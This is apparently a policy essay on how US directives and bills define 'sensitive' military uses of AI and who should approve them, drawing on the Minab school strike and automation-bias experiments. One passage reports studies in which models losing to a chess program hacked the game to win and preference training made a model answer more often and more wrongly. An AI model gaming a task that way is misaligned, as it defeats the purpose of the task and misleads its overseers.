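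Gillibrand's bill does not provide for waiving this approval. The secretary would normally have to give the defence committees 15 days' notice before first deploying a category, but in extraordinary circumstances could notify them up to 48 hours afterwards. Because the notice concerns a category, a second targeting program in the same category might not require another notice, even if it were quite different.

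For some uses, approval would make no difference because another part of the bill bans them. Nuclear target selection, for example, is on both the approval list and the banned list. The bill also bans autonomous weapons, except for some that resemble the directive's exempt classes, with their own conditions. For any other autonomous weapon, the secretary would have to petition Congress, and both houses would have to pass a joint resolution naming the weapon and its permitted missions, which would be valid for three years. Kuntz's firing network would therefore need Congress's approval, not just the secretary's, if it fired without a person choosing the targets.

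The bill defines the equipment that defensive weapons may attack as including military vehicles, ships and aircraft, but not individuals. The definition does not require the equipment to be unoccupied, so a supervised weapon may fire at a crewed bomber, as air defence has to. It also gives no special protection to a friendly crew.

### Two levels of risk

The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would make it policy to use AI as much as practicable under continuous human oversight. It would also sort systems into two levels. An autonomous weapon would be at level 1 if its failure would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and at level 2 if the risk would be moderate to high.

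Any other AI capability is at level 2 if it uses legally protected personal or health data, or if its failure would severely affect the department's ability to carry out the capability's mission. Civilian deaths are not a criterion. A program that reads soldiers' medical records would qualify automatically, but one that recommends targets would qualify only if bad recommendations would severely affect the mission, and an official could argue that a few wrong targets among thousands would not.

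The levels would have few consequences. At both level 1 and level 2, the under secretary for research and engineering would have to verify a covered system before development and again before fielding, consulting the Vice Chairman the second time. The bill would not send the more dangerous weapons to a more senior official. The only extra step it adds at level 2 is a privacy assessment for AI capabilities.

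The bill's exemptions are wide. One covers supervised autonomous weapons that attack equipment "to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". The directive has a similar exemption but limits it to local defence of bases and crewed craft, a limit the bill drops. A lawyer could argue that a supervised network firing at hundreds of tanks or landing ships was intercepting a saturation attack, and the bill would then exempt Kuntz's main example. "Intercept" more naturally suggests shooting down something already on its way, but the text does not rule out the broader reading.

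Another exemption covers autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that are not weapons. This is hard to reconcile with the requirement to verify AI capabilities, since much of the software that counts as an AI capability is not a weapon. Whether Maven needed verification could depend on whether officials called it an AI capability or a semi-autonomous system.

A weapon that no operator monitors continuously could be exempt if the secretary personally found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, notified the defence committees and received no objection from any of them for 30 days. This test compares the weapon with what the force would otherwise use, as Maven's supporters want. The committees' power to object is legally doubtful, however, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions through such vetoes.

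The under secretary could also waive an updated legal review for a system deployed in a real conflict or for a compelling national interest. As drafted, the bill allows a temporary waiver "for longer than one year", but the senators may have meant no longer than one year.

Congress has already enacted a cruder test, based on the number of users. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the department to assess its "major" AI systems by January 2028, and a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Basumallik and colleagues object that some of the most powerful systems might be available to only a few users. The threshold would exclude a firing network with 40 trained operators but not a widely used program for writing memos.

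### Operations that Congress must hear about

Two federal statutes use the word "sensitive" for operations rather than technologies. Under section 130f of title 10 of the US Code, a sensitive military operation is, broadly, one outside a declared theatre of war in which US forces aim to kill or capture specific people, or fight to defend themselves or foreign partners. The defence secretary must notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 48 hours after such an operation. Operations in certain theatres of active conflict are exempt.

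Section 395 does the same for sensitive military cyber operations, with a more elaborate test. The section covers offensive and defensive operations meant to have effects outside places where US forces are already in hostilities. Planners rate factors such as the likely collateral effects, the chance of political retaliation and the chance that the other side will detect an operation meant to stay hidden. A medium or high rating on any one factor requires notice, and the secretary may add other operations. Covert actions are exempt, as are exercises to which all the affected countries consent.

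Both sections apply whether or not the forces use AI, so a drone strike on a named person is sensitive even if no algorithm is involved. But section 395 suggests that a test for each operation is workable, because military planners already grade individual cyber operations by their likely consequences. They could grade the robustness of an algorithm in a coming operation in the same way if they had the tools to measure it, but Kuntz finds that those tools are missing.

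These statutes would also be a poor model for her main case because they concentrate on operations outside recognised wars, where Congress might otherwise learn of the fighting late or not at all. Congress would certainly know about a war over Taiwan, and the use of a firing network in it would be sensitive because of its scale.

### How long an approval lasts

Approving a system can become much like approving an operation if approvals expire whenever conditions change. Under the 2023 directive, a variant of an approved weapon needs both senior approvals again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those that officials approved. The HALO Act has almost the same rule.

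This would cover a new model of the drone gun designed for jungle use. It might not cover the old desert-tested gun if a unit took it to the coast, because nobody would have made a variant. Overnight retraining creates the opposite problem. It changes the algorithm each time, so someone has to decide whether the change is substantial before asking three very senior people to review it. Officers who need the update by morning have a strong incentive to decide that the change isn't substantial.

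The Coons-Reed bill would make a verification valid for three years and extend it to any "substantially similar variant". The department would need a monitoring regime to detect changes in the environment, the data and how people use the system. This arrangement is a practical way to handle frequent retraining, but the under secretary might not see an algorithm again until several versions later. If the recognition software lost accuracy in a new country, the monitors would have to notice, and the bill sets no deadline for acting on their findings.

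Gillibrand's bill comes closer to Kuntz's proposal, depending on how one reads it. It requires approval before "operational deployment", which it defines as using an AI system in an operational mission, contingency or other real-world military activity. Read literally, this means every new mission needs another written determination. But the official must determine whether the application meets the requirements for testing, documentation and training, and most of these stay the same from one mission to the next. The bill also refers to approving an application rather than a mission. The more natural reading is that one approval covers the documented missions and environments, and that a force perhaps needs a new one when it goes beyond them.

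The HALO Act would require designers to build covered weapons so that, during a campaign, the designated commander conducts a review before the weapon uses force against previously unauthorised targets or materially expands its set of targets or its area. The designated commander is the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain with operational or administrative command over the weapon. Read literally, this definition could include a combatant commander but not the defence secretary, who is a civilian.

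Suppose a force may use a weapon against tanks in one valley and wants to send it into the next. The commander would have to consider the new valley, with its villages and different traffic. That is the kind of operational judgment Kuntz has in mind, at a lower level. But the commander has to make it only when the scope changes. If the first authorisation covered the whole country, the weapon could move from valley to valley without another review, and a commander who wanted to avoid further reviews could draft a broad authorisation at the start.

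The bill also limits what an uncrewed weapon may do after losing its link to the operator. The weapon could complete an attack on a target that an authorised person had selected, as the Ukrainian drones do under jamming, but could not switch to one that nobody had selected.

### What is in force in December 2026

NSPM-11 gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. The memorandum calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command. The secretary, Pete Hegseth, had been less cautious in a January strategy memo, arguing that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment".

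There is no public sign that the department has issued the new directive, although it could have done so without an announcement. The defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the department to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change, so they may learn of one before the public does. The 2023 text remains the latest public version, so its exemptions and approvals are the best available guide to current practice.

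Congress could still pass a law that supersedes the department's policy. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill for fiscal 2027 whose provisions on autonomous weapons and AI largely follow the Coons-Reed text, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The committee's version does not directly address the directive's waiver, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still use it.

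The House committee's draft was much less detailed. It would give the department a year to update its policy and require procedures for identifying the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force that involves autonomous or AI-enabled systems. It would not specify what rank they must hold.

The Senate committee voted 18 to 9 for its bill, as the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* records. On 14 July, a motion for the full Senate to begin considering the bill failed 50 to 46 because it needed 60 votes, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House passed its own bill on 22 July.

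On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released text they described as negotiated. The House released a version the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that some differences remained. The Senate leaders did not mention autonomous weapons in their announcement, and the Coons-Reed provision may not have survived the negotiations. Neither that provision nor the House alternative was law at that point.

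| Rule and status | Test | What follows, and who decides | Main exemptions or waivers | Approval for each operation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09; 2023 text is the latest public version | Weapon selects and engages targets by itself | Two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman approve before development and before fielding | Most defensive weapons; anything that is not a weapon; deputy secretary may waive for urgent need | No |
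| 2024 framework; rescinded June 2026 | AI output is a principal basis for a decision with significant risks | Agency follows minimum practices; some uses prohibited | Chief AI officer could waive the practices | No |
| Political Declaration; not binding | "High-consequence", undefined | Senior officials oversee development and deployment | None set out | No |
| Gillibrand's bill; not law | Listed uses, including support for lethal targeting | One official, at least an under secretary or the Vice Chairman, approves before operational deployment | No waiver of approval; notice to Congress may come afterwards | Probably not, though the wording is open |
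| HALO Act; not law | AI-enabled weapon identifies, selects or engages targets by itself | Joint senior review before development and before fielding | Some defensive weapons; systems that only identify targets | No, but a commander reviews wider targets or areas |
| Coons-Reed bill; largely adopted in Senate committee's June draft, not law | Autonomous weapon or AI capability, at one of two risk levels | Research under secretary verifies before development and before fielding, for three years | Ten exemptions; legal update can be waived | No |
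| Section 130f; in force | Mainly operations to kill or capture specific people, or in defence of forces and partners | Secretary notifies Congress within 48 hours afterwards | Certain theatres of active conflict | No, only notice |
| Section 395; in force | Cyber operation with a medium or high rating for listed risks | Secretary notifies Congress within 48 hours afterwards | Covert action; agreed exercises | No, only notice |

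None of these rules clearly requires a senior official to approve the use of AI before each operation. The approvals they require are generally for a system or an application, and for individual operations they require only notice to Congress afterward. Kuntz's proposal would require senior officials to make a decision that American law and policy do not now require of them, unless the secret parts of the rules of engagement already do.

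## What could make a use sensitive

A definition of "sensitive" has to work before an operation starts, when staff officers know the plan but not which of the algorithm's answers will be wrong. The definition could depend on what the algorithm does, what or whom it targets, how fast the operation moves, what a mistake could lead to, or what kind of software is involved. Each of these criteria seems reasonable in the abstract but runs into problems when applied to real systems.

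### Six cases

Six uses of algorithms cover most of the difficulties:

- Software scans video for roadside bombs, and analysts check what it finds.
- A system such as Maven nominates hundreds of targets a day, and a person has to approve each one.
- A missile defence battery, such as Iron Dome or Patriot, launches interceptors automatically.
- A drone loses its link and completes its attack on the target its operator chose.
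- A language model summarises the intelligence on a building for an officer who is planning strikes.
- A firing network of the kind Kuntz describes attacks an invasion force across a whole theatre of war.

To test a criterion on these cases, we need some view of the right answers. Approval before an operation is most useful when a mistake could kill many people before anyone notices it, and when planners can learn beforehand the facts that make a mistake more or less likely. On that basis, the firing network and the nominating system deserve a senior official's attention, while the bomb-scanning software and the single drone do not. Missile defence deserves it when friendly or civilian aircraft are in the same airspace, as they were over Iraq in 2003. The building summary is the hardest case, because it is harmless as background reading but could be deadly if an officer orders a strike because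 of it. People who object to machines killing at all would say the drone deserves a senior official's attention too.

### The algorithm's part in the attack

The most familiar test is whether the algorithm selects or attacks a target that no person has chosen. The test needs careful wording because a system can be autonomous in one function and not in another. For example, a firing network could find and rank targets by itself but wait for an officer to fire. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, a paper from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, recommends stating which functions are autonomous, within what limits, and how those limits will work in practice.

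The test covers automatic missile defence, and the firing network if it fires by itself. It rightly leaves out the bomb-scanning software and the drone. But it could also cover some very old weapons. From May 1943, aircraft dropped the Mk-24 "Fido", a torpedo that homed in on the sound of German submarines. CNAS (2021) describes it as the first mass-produced American weapon of this kind. Whether Fido would need the secretary's approval depends on whether the crew had picked out a particular submarine before dropping the torpedo.

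Its worst fault is that it leaves out the nominating system and the building summary, because a person makes the final decision in both. Yet Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, and the Pentagon draw the line in roughly this place, even though they have been in a public dispute over limits on military use. According to CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive has warned about autonomous weapons that would choose whom to kill on their own. Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* quotes Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth telling senators, "We follow the law and humans make decisions". Neither statement is much help with software that recommends a target to a person who then approves it.

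Changing "selects" to "selects or recommends" would cover the nominating system, but it would also cover the bomb-scanning software, which recommends objects for analysts to examine. The wider wording therefore needs a second condition.

### People as targets

A use could be sensitive if the algorithm identifies or attacks individual people. Kuntz reports the humanitarian concern that an algorithm might learn what makes someone a legitimate target but be unable to handle the situation correctly if that person is a child. Recognising a fighter also depends heavily on the place. An algorithm that treats a rifle as a sign of a fighter will make many mistakes where herders carry rifles, and planners can find out before the operation whether they do.

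However, the firing network attacks tanks and landing ships, so the test leaves out the largest of the six cases. Counting the crews inside as targets would include it, but then almost every military target would meet the test. The test also covers some careful work, such as a search for one enemy commander in which a dozen analysts spend months checking a match that software suggested.

### Civilians nearby

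Planners could call a use sensitive if homes, schools or other civilian sites lie within a set distance of the expected targets. They can check this on a map. The test also fits Kuntz's view that an algorithm should need more confidence where soldiers and civilians mix.

A test based on whether populated areas are nearby would give a strange result for missile defence. Iron Dome fires at missiles heading for populated areas, so it would need extra approval because it protects people. The test also leaves out the risk to friendly troops. A battle in an empty desert would need no extra approval, even if an ally's tanks looked just like the enemy's.

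If a database lists a school as part of a naval base, an officer who relies on it will find no civilians there. The test therefore gives false reassurance where the data are worst. Planners can reduce this risk by checking the whole surrounding area against other sources, such as recent satellite images and public maps.

### The number of targets

A use could be sensitive because of the number of targets involved, for instance if a system nominates or attacks more than 100 a day. Watson (2026), in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, describes traditional lethality as "contained, episodic, and human-directed", and a numerical limit would single out uses that no longer fit that description.

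This is easy to apply, and it covers both the nominating system and the firing network. It leaves out the building summary, although striking one wrong building can kill more people than striking a hundred well-chosen targets. It covers missile defence only during a heavy attack, when nobody has time to ask for approval. Staff could also avoid the limit by dividing 300 targets among four programs, so the count would have to cover the whole operation.

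A high number of targets is dangerous partly because people cannot check them all properly, so a force with enough reviewers might handle 200 targets a day more safely than a tired officer handles 20.

### Time left for review

A use could be sensitive if reviewers have less than 30 minutes on average for each target. Planners can estimate this time by multiplying the number of reviewers by the hours each works in a day, then dividing by the number of targets the system nominates that day. For example, twenty reviewers who work ten hours each provide 200 hours a day, which allows 30 minutes for each of 400 targets, or 12 minutes for each of 1,000.

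Kuntz's term "time-sensitive" needs a number like this. Americans for Responsible Innovation want Congress to set a statutory minimum for human involvement in lethal engagement decisions, which could be written as a minimum time per target. Commanders with 1,000 targets could keep 30 minutes for each by finding 50 reviewers or by attacking fewer targets. Either would make the strikes safer without involving the secretary.

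The average review time doesn't show how reviewers divide their time among targets. That is a minor fault, since they should spend longer on a building in a city than on a tank in a field. A bigger fault is that the test covers nearly all missile defence, including a battery on an empty coast. Iron Dome, for example, reportedly takes 15 seconds from launch to impact. The test would probably cover the drone too, because its operator may have only seconds to choose a target. It also leaves out slow reviews in which everyone relies on the same wrong record.

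### Risk of escalation

A use could also be sensitive if it might start or widen a war. Kuntz worries about the pressure to fire first in a crisis. A theatre-wide firing network would add to that pressure, so it would count as sensitive.

In their introduction to a collection of articles on AI and the decision to go to war, Erskine and Miller write that AI could enter that decision through automated self-defence and through decision-support systems. An automated missile defence battery might shoot down an aircraft from a country that is not at war, and a mistaken summary from a decision-support system might persuade a government that an attack was coming. The test therefore covers some systems that look much less threatening than a firing network.

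Planners would have to guess how a foreign government will react, though they already do so when they grade cyber operations. A more serious objection is that the risk of escalation depends mostly on the operation, which makes it a poor way to decide which algorithms are sensitive, even if it is a good reason to involve a senior official in a crisis. A pilot who shoots down the same aircraft without an algorithm creates the same crisis. Once a war is under way, the test would also leave out most uses of the nominating system, even if it produced thousands of targets.

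### Type of algorithm

Kuntz would keep generative AI out of sensitive uses until it improves significantly. She argues that its errors are partly random, that nobody can predict their rate precisely, and that experts don't understand well how it works. When she wrote in 2025, methods for measuring how much confidence to place in an answer were still at the research stage. Without such a measure, commanders could not set the adjustable confidence threshold she wants.

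She also cites a study in which training on human preferences made a language model give more wrong answers. The model had sometimes said it did not know, but raters disliked this, so it learned to answer more questions. Suppose a model used to answer 60 questions out of 100 and got 10 wrong, and after training it answers 90 and gets 30 wrong. It now gives ten more right answers and twenty more wrong ones. In targeting, the harm from the extra wrong answers could far outweigh the benefit of the extra right ones, because "I don't know what this building is" may be the most useful thing an officer can read. In another study she cites, advanced models that were losing to a chess program often hacked the game to win.

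Kuntz would still let intelligence analysts use generative AI if they know the risks. She expects it to become suitable for sensitive uses eventually, but thinks the Pentagon should wait for commercial companies to solve the problem.

According to Lyngaas, multiple sources familiar with US operations said that Claude and similar tools sifted data and flagged potential targets during the 2026 war with Iran. The New York Times (2026) described a more limited role, in which Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reported that Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. These accounts are compatible if officers turned points of interest into targets by accepting them. In that case, a single program would both help an analyst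 and help to choose a target, two uses that Kuntz distinguishes.

Whether this was reckless depends on how reliable the models are at this work. Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that generative AI is unfit for targeting because it makes things up and is often only 50% accurate. But that figure means little unless the task is specified, because a model could fail half of a set of hard problems and still summarise a two-page report correctly almost every time. Models have also improved greatly since Kuntz wrote, so the studies she cites are weak evidence about the models in use at the end of 2026.

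An approving authority needs to know how often a summary leaves out or invents something that would change the decision to strike, and they cannot infer that from general progress in AI either. Staff could measure this error rate by having the model summarize old files on buildings whose use they now know for certain. If it made no serious error in 300 summaries, they could be about 95% confident that its error rate on such files was below 1%. To be as confident that the rate was below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 summaries without a serious error. At 1,000 buildings a day, even a 0.1% error rate would mean one bad summary a day on average. There is no public sign that the Pentagon has measured this rate for Claude in Maven.

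Such a test also suggests that the difficulty of spotting errors in fluent prose is a better reason than randomness to single out generative AI. An analyst can tell at a glance that image recognition software has drawn a box around a lorry instead of a missile launcher, but has to open the original documents to find out that a summary omitted a school. Staff can plan for random errors if they occur at a steady rate. The rate may change when the model receives unfamiliar files, but image recognition has the same weakness when the season or the camouflage changes.

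A use could count as sensitive if the decision to attack relies on generative AI. This test would cover the building summary, but not the Patriot software of 2003 or any firing network that relied on older methods. Kuntz bars generative AI from sensitive uses, so under her scheme every use that met the test would be banned, and the secretary would have none to approve.

The type of algorithm works better as a reason to attach conditions once another test has found a use sensitive. Kuntz takes a similar approach to reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm works out its own strategy for reaching a goal. Because people may specify the goal badly, she would limit where and for how long the algorithm is used, or require it to check back for further direction.

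### The seven tests compared

| Is the use sensitive if it... | Bomb-scanning software | Nominating system | Missile defence | Drone without its link | Building summary | Firing network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| selects or attacks a target no person chose? | No | No | Yes | No | No | If it fires by itself |
| targets individual people? | No | For some targets | No | If the operator chose a person | No | No |
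| has civilians nearby? | Near towns | Near towns | Over cities | Near towns | In towns | At ports, less so at sea |
| handles over 100 targets a day? | No | Yes | In a heavy attack | No | No | Yes |
| leaves under 30 minutes to review each target? | No | If reviewers are few | Yes | Usually | If reviewers are few | Yes |
| could start or widen a war? | Rarely | Mainly in a crisis | Mainly in a crisis | Rarely | Mainly in a crisis | Yes |
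| relies on generative AI? | No | If it includes a language model | No | No | Yes | If it includes a language model |
| **Answer suggested above** | No | Yes | If friendly or civilian aircraft are near | No | If a strike relies on it | Yes |

The tests that use the number of targets and the review time come closest to the bottom row. Both are based on the assumption that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes if they have few enough targets and enough time to review them.

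### Human review and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, has identified by name at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. This count is more reliable than the higher totals in earlier press reports, such as 175.

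The evidence of American responsibility is strong, although the US military had not officially acknowledged it by September. Experts who reviewed images of the fragments found them consistent with a Tomahawk cruise missile, and the United States is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks, according to Just Security. The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall was built between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times. People briefed on the preliminary investigation told The New York Times that officers at US Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated data.

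AI's role is much less certain. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in the campaign and help choose weapons (Klare, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, 2026), but that does not establish that Maven proposed the school. Bloomberg reported that it did, but the Pentagon's inquiry was still unpublished in late October and AI's role remained unresolved (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Both accounts could be right. Maven could have recommended the site because people had left a wrong record in a database, and a person could then have approved it.

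Bloomberg also described the findings of the unreleased inquiry. Erfan (2026) summarises them in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter article whose headline makes a stronger claim than its text. According to Erfan, an analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, likewise reports a missed note and unconnected systems. Erfan adds that Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no civilian-harm official reviewed the site. Maven had cut hours of work on target lists to minutes, and some staff reportedly expected it to flag old intelligence, but it did not. Palantir, which makes Maven, denied responsibility for the underlying data and said there was no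 evidence that its software was at fault.

CNN's sources, by contrast, said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did warn users to verify old intelligence again, and that people ignored the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. It is not clear whether this platform was Maven. The difference matters because better warnings would help staff who were relying on them, but not staff who were already ignoring them.

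Human review did not prevent the strike in any of these accounts. Semafor points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was a military target unless they compared new satellite photos with old ones. Another half-hour with the same record would probably not have helped them, but a recent photograph might have. Kuntz warns of user bias, the tendency to accept a result that fits what one already believes. Identifying a building inside a supposed naval base as a military target would have matched what reviewers already believed. The Brennan Center warns that people who are supposed to verify AI-generated targets may defer to the algorithm instead. That may have happened with the Minab strike, but the reviewers could also have deferred to the database.

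AI can make an old kind of error more frequent by increasing the number of targets an operator can engage, as Lawfare argues. Suppose one target record in 1,000 is dangerously out of date. A force that attacks 50 targets a day will hit such a site about once every 20 days, and may have time to find the cause before it happens again. At 1,000 targets a day, the rate Central Command reached over Iran, it will hit about one a day. A single strike cannot show whether reviewers make more mistakes with AI than without it, because the public does not know how many wrong targets they rejected.

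Human approval alone is a poor reason to exempt a use from the definition. The exemption should depend on whether the approver has a recent source that could show the recommendation to be wrong, and enough time to look at it.

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine intelligence for reasons to reject a target, according to Erfan. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command tightened its procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence. Software that can only remove targets from a list might save a school, and it would be perverse to delay its use until the secretary approves it. It could still do harm if reviewers stopped checking the targets it left on the list, so it should be exempt from the secretary's approval only if people keep checking those targets.

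### A list, a test, or both

The rules of engagement could define sensitive uses by a fixed list, a general test, or a list that someone has the power to extend.

A planner can quickly check whether a fixed list of sensitive uses includes "theatre-wide firing network". But a list goes out of date, and its entries depend on what people call things. A list written in early 2025 might well have omitted language models that summarise intelligence. If a unit later connected such a model to its targeting software, the model would have a completely different use under the same name.

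A general test can cover uses that nobody expected, but the staff who apply it will usually be the ones who want to use the system. Two headquarters could reach opposite conclusions about the same building summary, each in good faith. To avoid asking Washington, a busy headquarters could also decide that its reviewers have enough time.

A list of sensitive uses that officials can add to makes the obvious cases clear and leaves room for new ones. Senator Gillibrand's bill takes roughly this form. The weakness of this approach is that officials might not add a use until it has killed people. It would help to let any commander in the chain add a use for a particular operation, but allow only the secretary to remove one. This would fit the standing rules of engagement, which already let commanders restrict what the secretary has approved.

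But a power to add uses includes no criterion for when to add them. Combining the power with a general test would give planners a reason to raise a new use before the operation instead of after an accident.

### A definition that fits most of the cases

Theatre-wide firing networks and systems that nominate targets for a bombing campaign would always be on the list. Any other use would be sensitive if it met all three of these conditions:

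1. The algorithm selects, recommends or describes things to attack, or carries out the attack.
2. The plan does not give a person the time and duty to check each target, before the attack, against a recent source that the algorithm did not produce.
3. One mistake, or the same mistake repeated, could kill many civilians or friendly troops, or could start or widen a war.

The bomb-scanning software is not sensitive under this definition, because analysts look at the video themselves. The single drone is not sensitive either, if its operator chose the target from live pictures and the drone cannot switch to another. Several hundred such drones with the same recognition software would be worth reassessing, since a shared fault could send many of them to the wrong place after they lost their links.

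Missile defence that fires automatically always meets the first two conditions. It meets the third if airliners or friendly aircraft are nearby, but usually not on an empty coast. The building summary is sensitive if the officer will read nothing else, but not if the plan requires someone to open the original reports and look at a recent image. The firing network and the nominating system are on the list, so nobody has to argue about whether they are sensitive.

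This matches the answers suggested for all six cases, but that is weak support because the cases helped to shape it. "Many" and "recent" still need numbers, and any numbers will be somewhat arbitrary. A photograph from last month may be good enough for a bridge but useless for a lorry, which can move. The second condition also depends on what the plan requires, and people may not follow the plan. Even if it requires a careful check of every target, a tired officer could spend the night pressing "accept" without checking.

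The definition also would not stop a unit from using missile defence to protect itself, because reserved measures do not limit self-defence. Applying the definition correctly would not ensure that the algorithm works. The Cipher Brief's *Futuristic Targeting Is Already Here* cautions that human involvement or rules of engagement at the start may not be enough when systems have glitches, hallucinations and bias.

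The definition's most awkward fault is that it leaves out uses that involve no algorithm. It would have required the secretary's approval for the use of Maven over Iran, but not if officers had typed the same outdated coordinates into a missile from a paper list, even though the missile would have hit the same school.

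## Who should give the approval

Kuntz gives the decision on approving sensitive uses of AI to the defence secretary, on the premise that a senior official should judge the risk. Rank alone does not make anyone a better judge of an algorithm, so the premise depends on what senior officials know, whom they answer to and how much pressure they are under.

### What rank might add

A defence secretary usually knows more than a field commander about the politics of a war. Suppose a firing network defending Taiwan could also attack radars on the Chinese mainland. Whether such an attack would widen the war might depend on private talks with Beijing or on what Japan allows American aircraft to do from its bases. Few people outside the capitals involved would know about either.

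Senior officials are also better placed to see the combined effect of many separate strikes. An essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers how decision-support systems let forces find and attack lawful targets faster and in greater numbers. An operator may correctly judge that a bridge is a lawful target without knowing that it is the last bridge out of a city.

However, the secretary knows much less than people on the spot about local conditions such as snow, farmers' drones or a school visit. This is not a serious problem if the secretary sets only the outer limits, because the standing rules let commanders add restrictions of their own at once. But commanders cannot loosen the secretary's limits themselves. If the secretary bans automatic fire near a coast because of airliners, and the airlines then stop flying there, the local commander still has to ask Washington to lift the ban.

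Accountability could justify requiring the secretary's approval even if the secretary's judgment were no better than a general's. Voters elect the president, who appoints the secretary with the Senate's consent, and Congress can summon the secretary to explain a decision. But the secretary answers to Congress for what the department does even without signing, so a signature mainly adds evidence that the secretary knew about a particular risk and accepted it.

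That evidence is of little use if the secretary signs without reading. A busy secretary could approve requests as mechanically as the officer who kept accepting Maven's conclusions. Officers can also approve AI-enhanced technologies without trusting them, which Lushenko (2023) calls a serious problem in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*.

Kuntz expects other officials and their staffs to scrutinize the request. This can work well if they are free to recommend refusal, but not if they report to the people who want it approved. Secrecy is another problem because voters cannot judge an approval they never hear about, although Congress can ask about it in private.

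The secretary is also far from the fighting. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification in favor of their own. An official planning weeks ahead could think calmly about airliners and decide what crews must check before they fire. However, a reserved measure would not have bound this crew, because they believed they were defending their ship.

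Officials in Washington face their own pressures. Americans for Responsible Innovation quote Hegseth's call for AI adoption at "wartime speed", and a secretary who wanted speed above all could approve every sensitive use on the first day of a war. Supporters of the proposal can reply that the rule has to suit many secretaries, and that even a hurried one would have to take responsibility by name. The rule might therefore still be useful under such a secretary, but it could also do harm, because soldiers might trust a system more if the secretary had approved it, even if nobody had examined it properly.

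The best reason to involve the secretary is therefore the secretary's political knowledge, which is more useful for judging whether an operation is worth the risk than for judging whether the algorithm works.

### Experiments on trust in algorithms

Researchers have tested whether people accept bad advice from a machine, but most of the people they tested were far less senior than the secretary. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aeroplane belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its tail.

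After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant did ten harder rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to answer and part of the aeroplane hidden. In most rounds they then received advice that the researchers said came from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers varied at random whether the advice was correct. They also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

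People with a moderate background in AI relied on the algorithm most. On an index that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience, the estimated chance that participants would change their answer after seeing the algorithm's advice was 20% at the lowest level, 25% at moderate levels and 16% at the highest. These figures include people who sensibly accepted correct advice. Participants got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so many of them had good reason to accept help.

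Horowitz and Kahn chose a task that relatively low-level personnel would do, not White House officials. Their experiment therefore cannot show whether a defence secretary who has had a few briefings on AI would know just enough to rely on it too much, though this is possible.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier public sample who had attended university and were no older than 25. Their main comparison used the easier rounds, in which people could check the algorithm's advice against the picture.

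| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice, as a share of all trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of doing so when the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice, as a share of all trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were about half as likely to follow wrong advice. The estimates in the third row adjust for practice scores, sex, age, AI background and attitudes to AI. The result is encouraging but does not prove that military training made the difference. The cadets were volunteers, fewer than half of those invited took part, and they did the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar.

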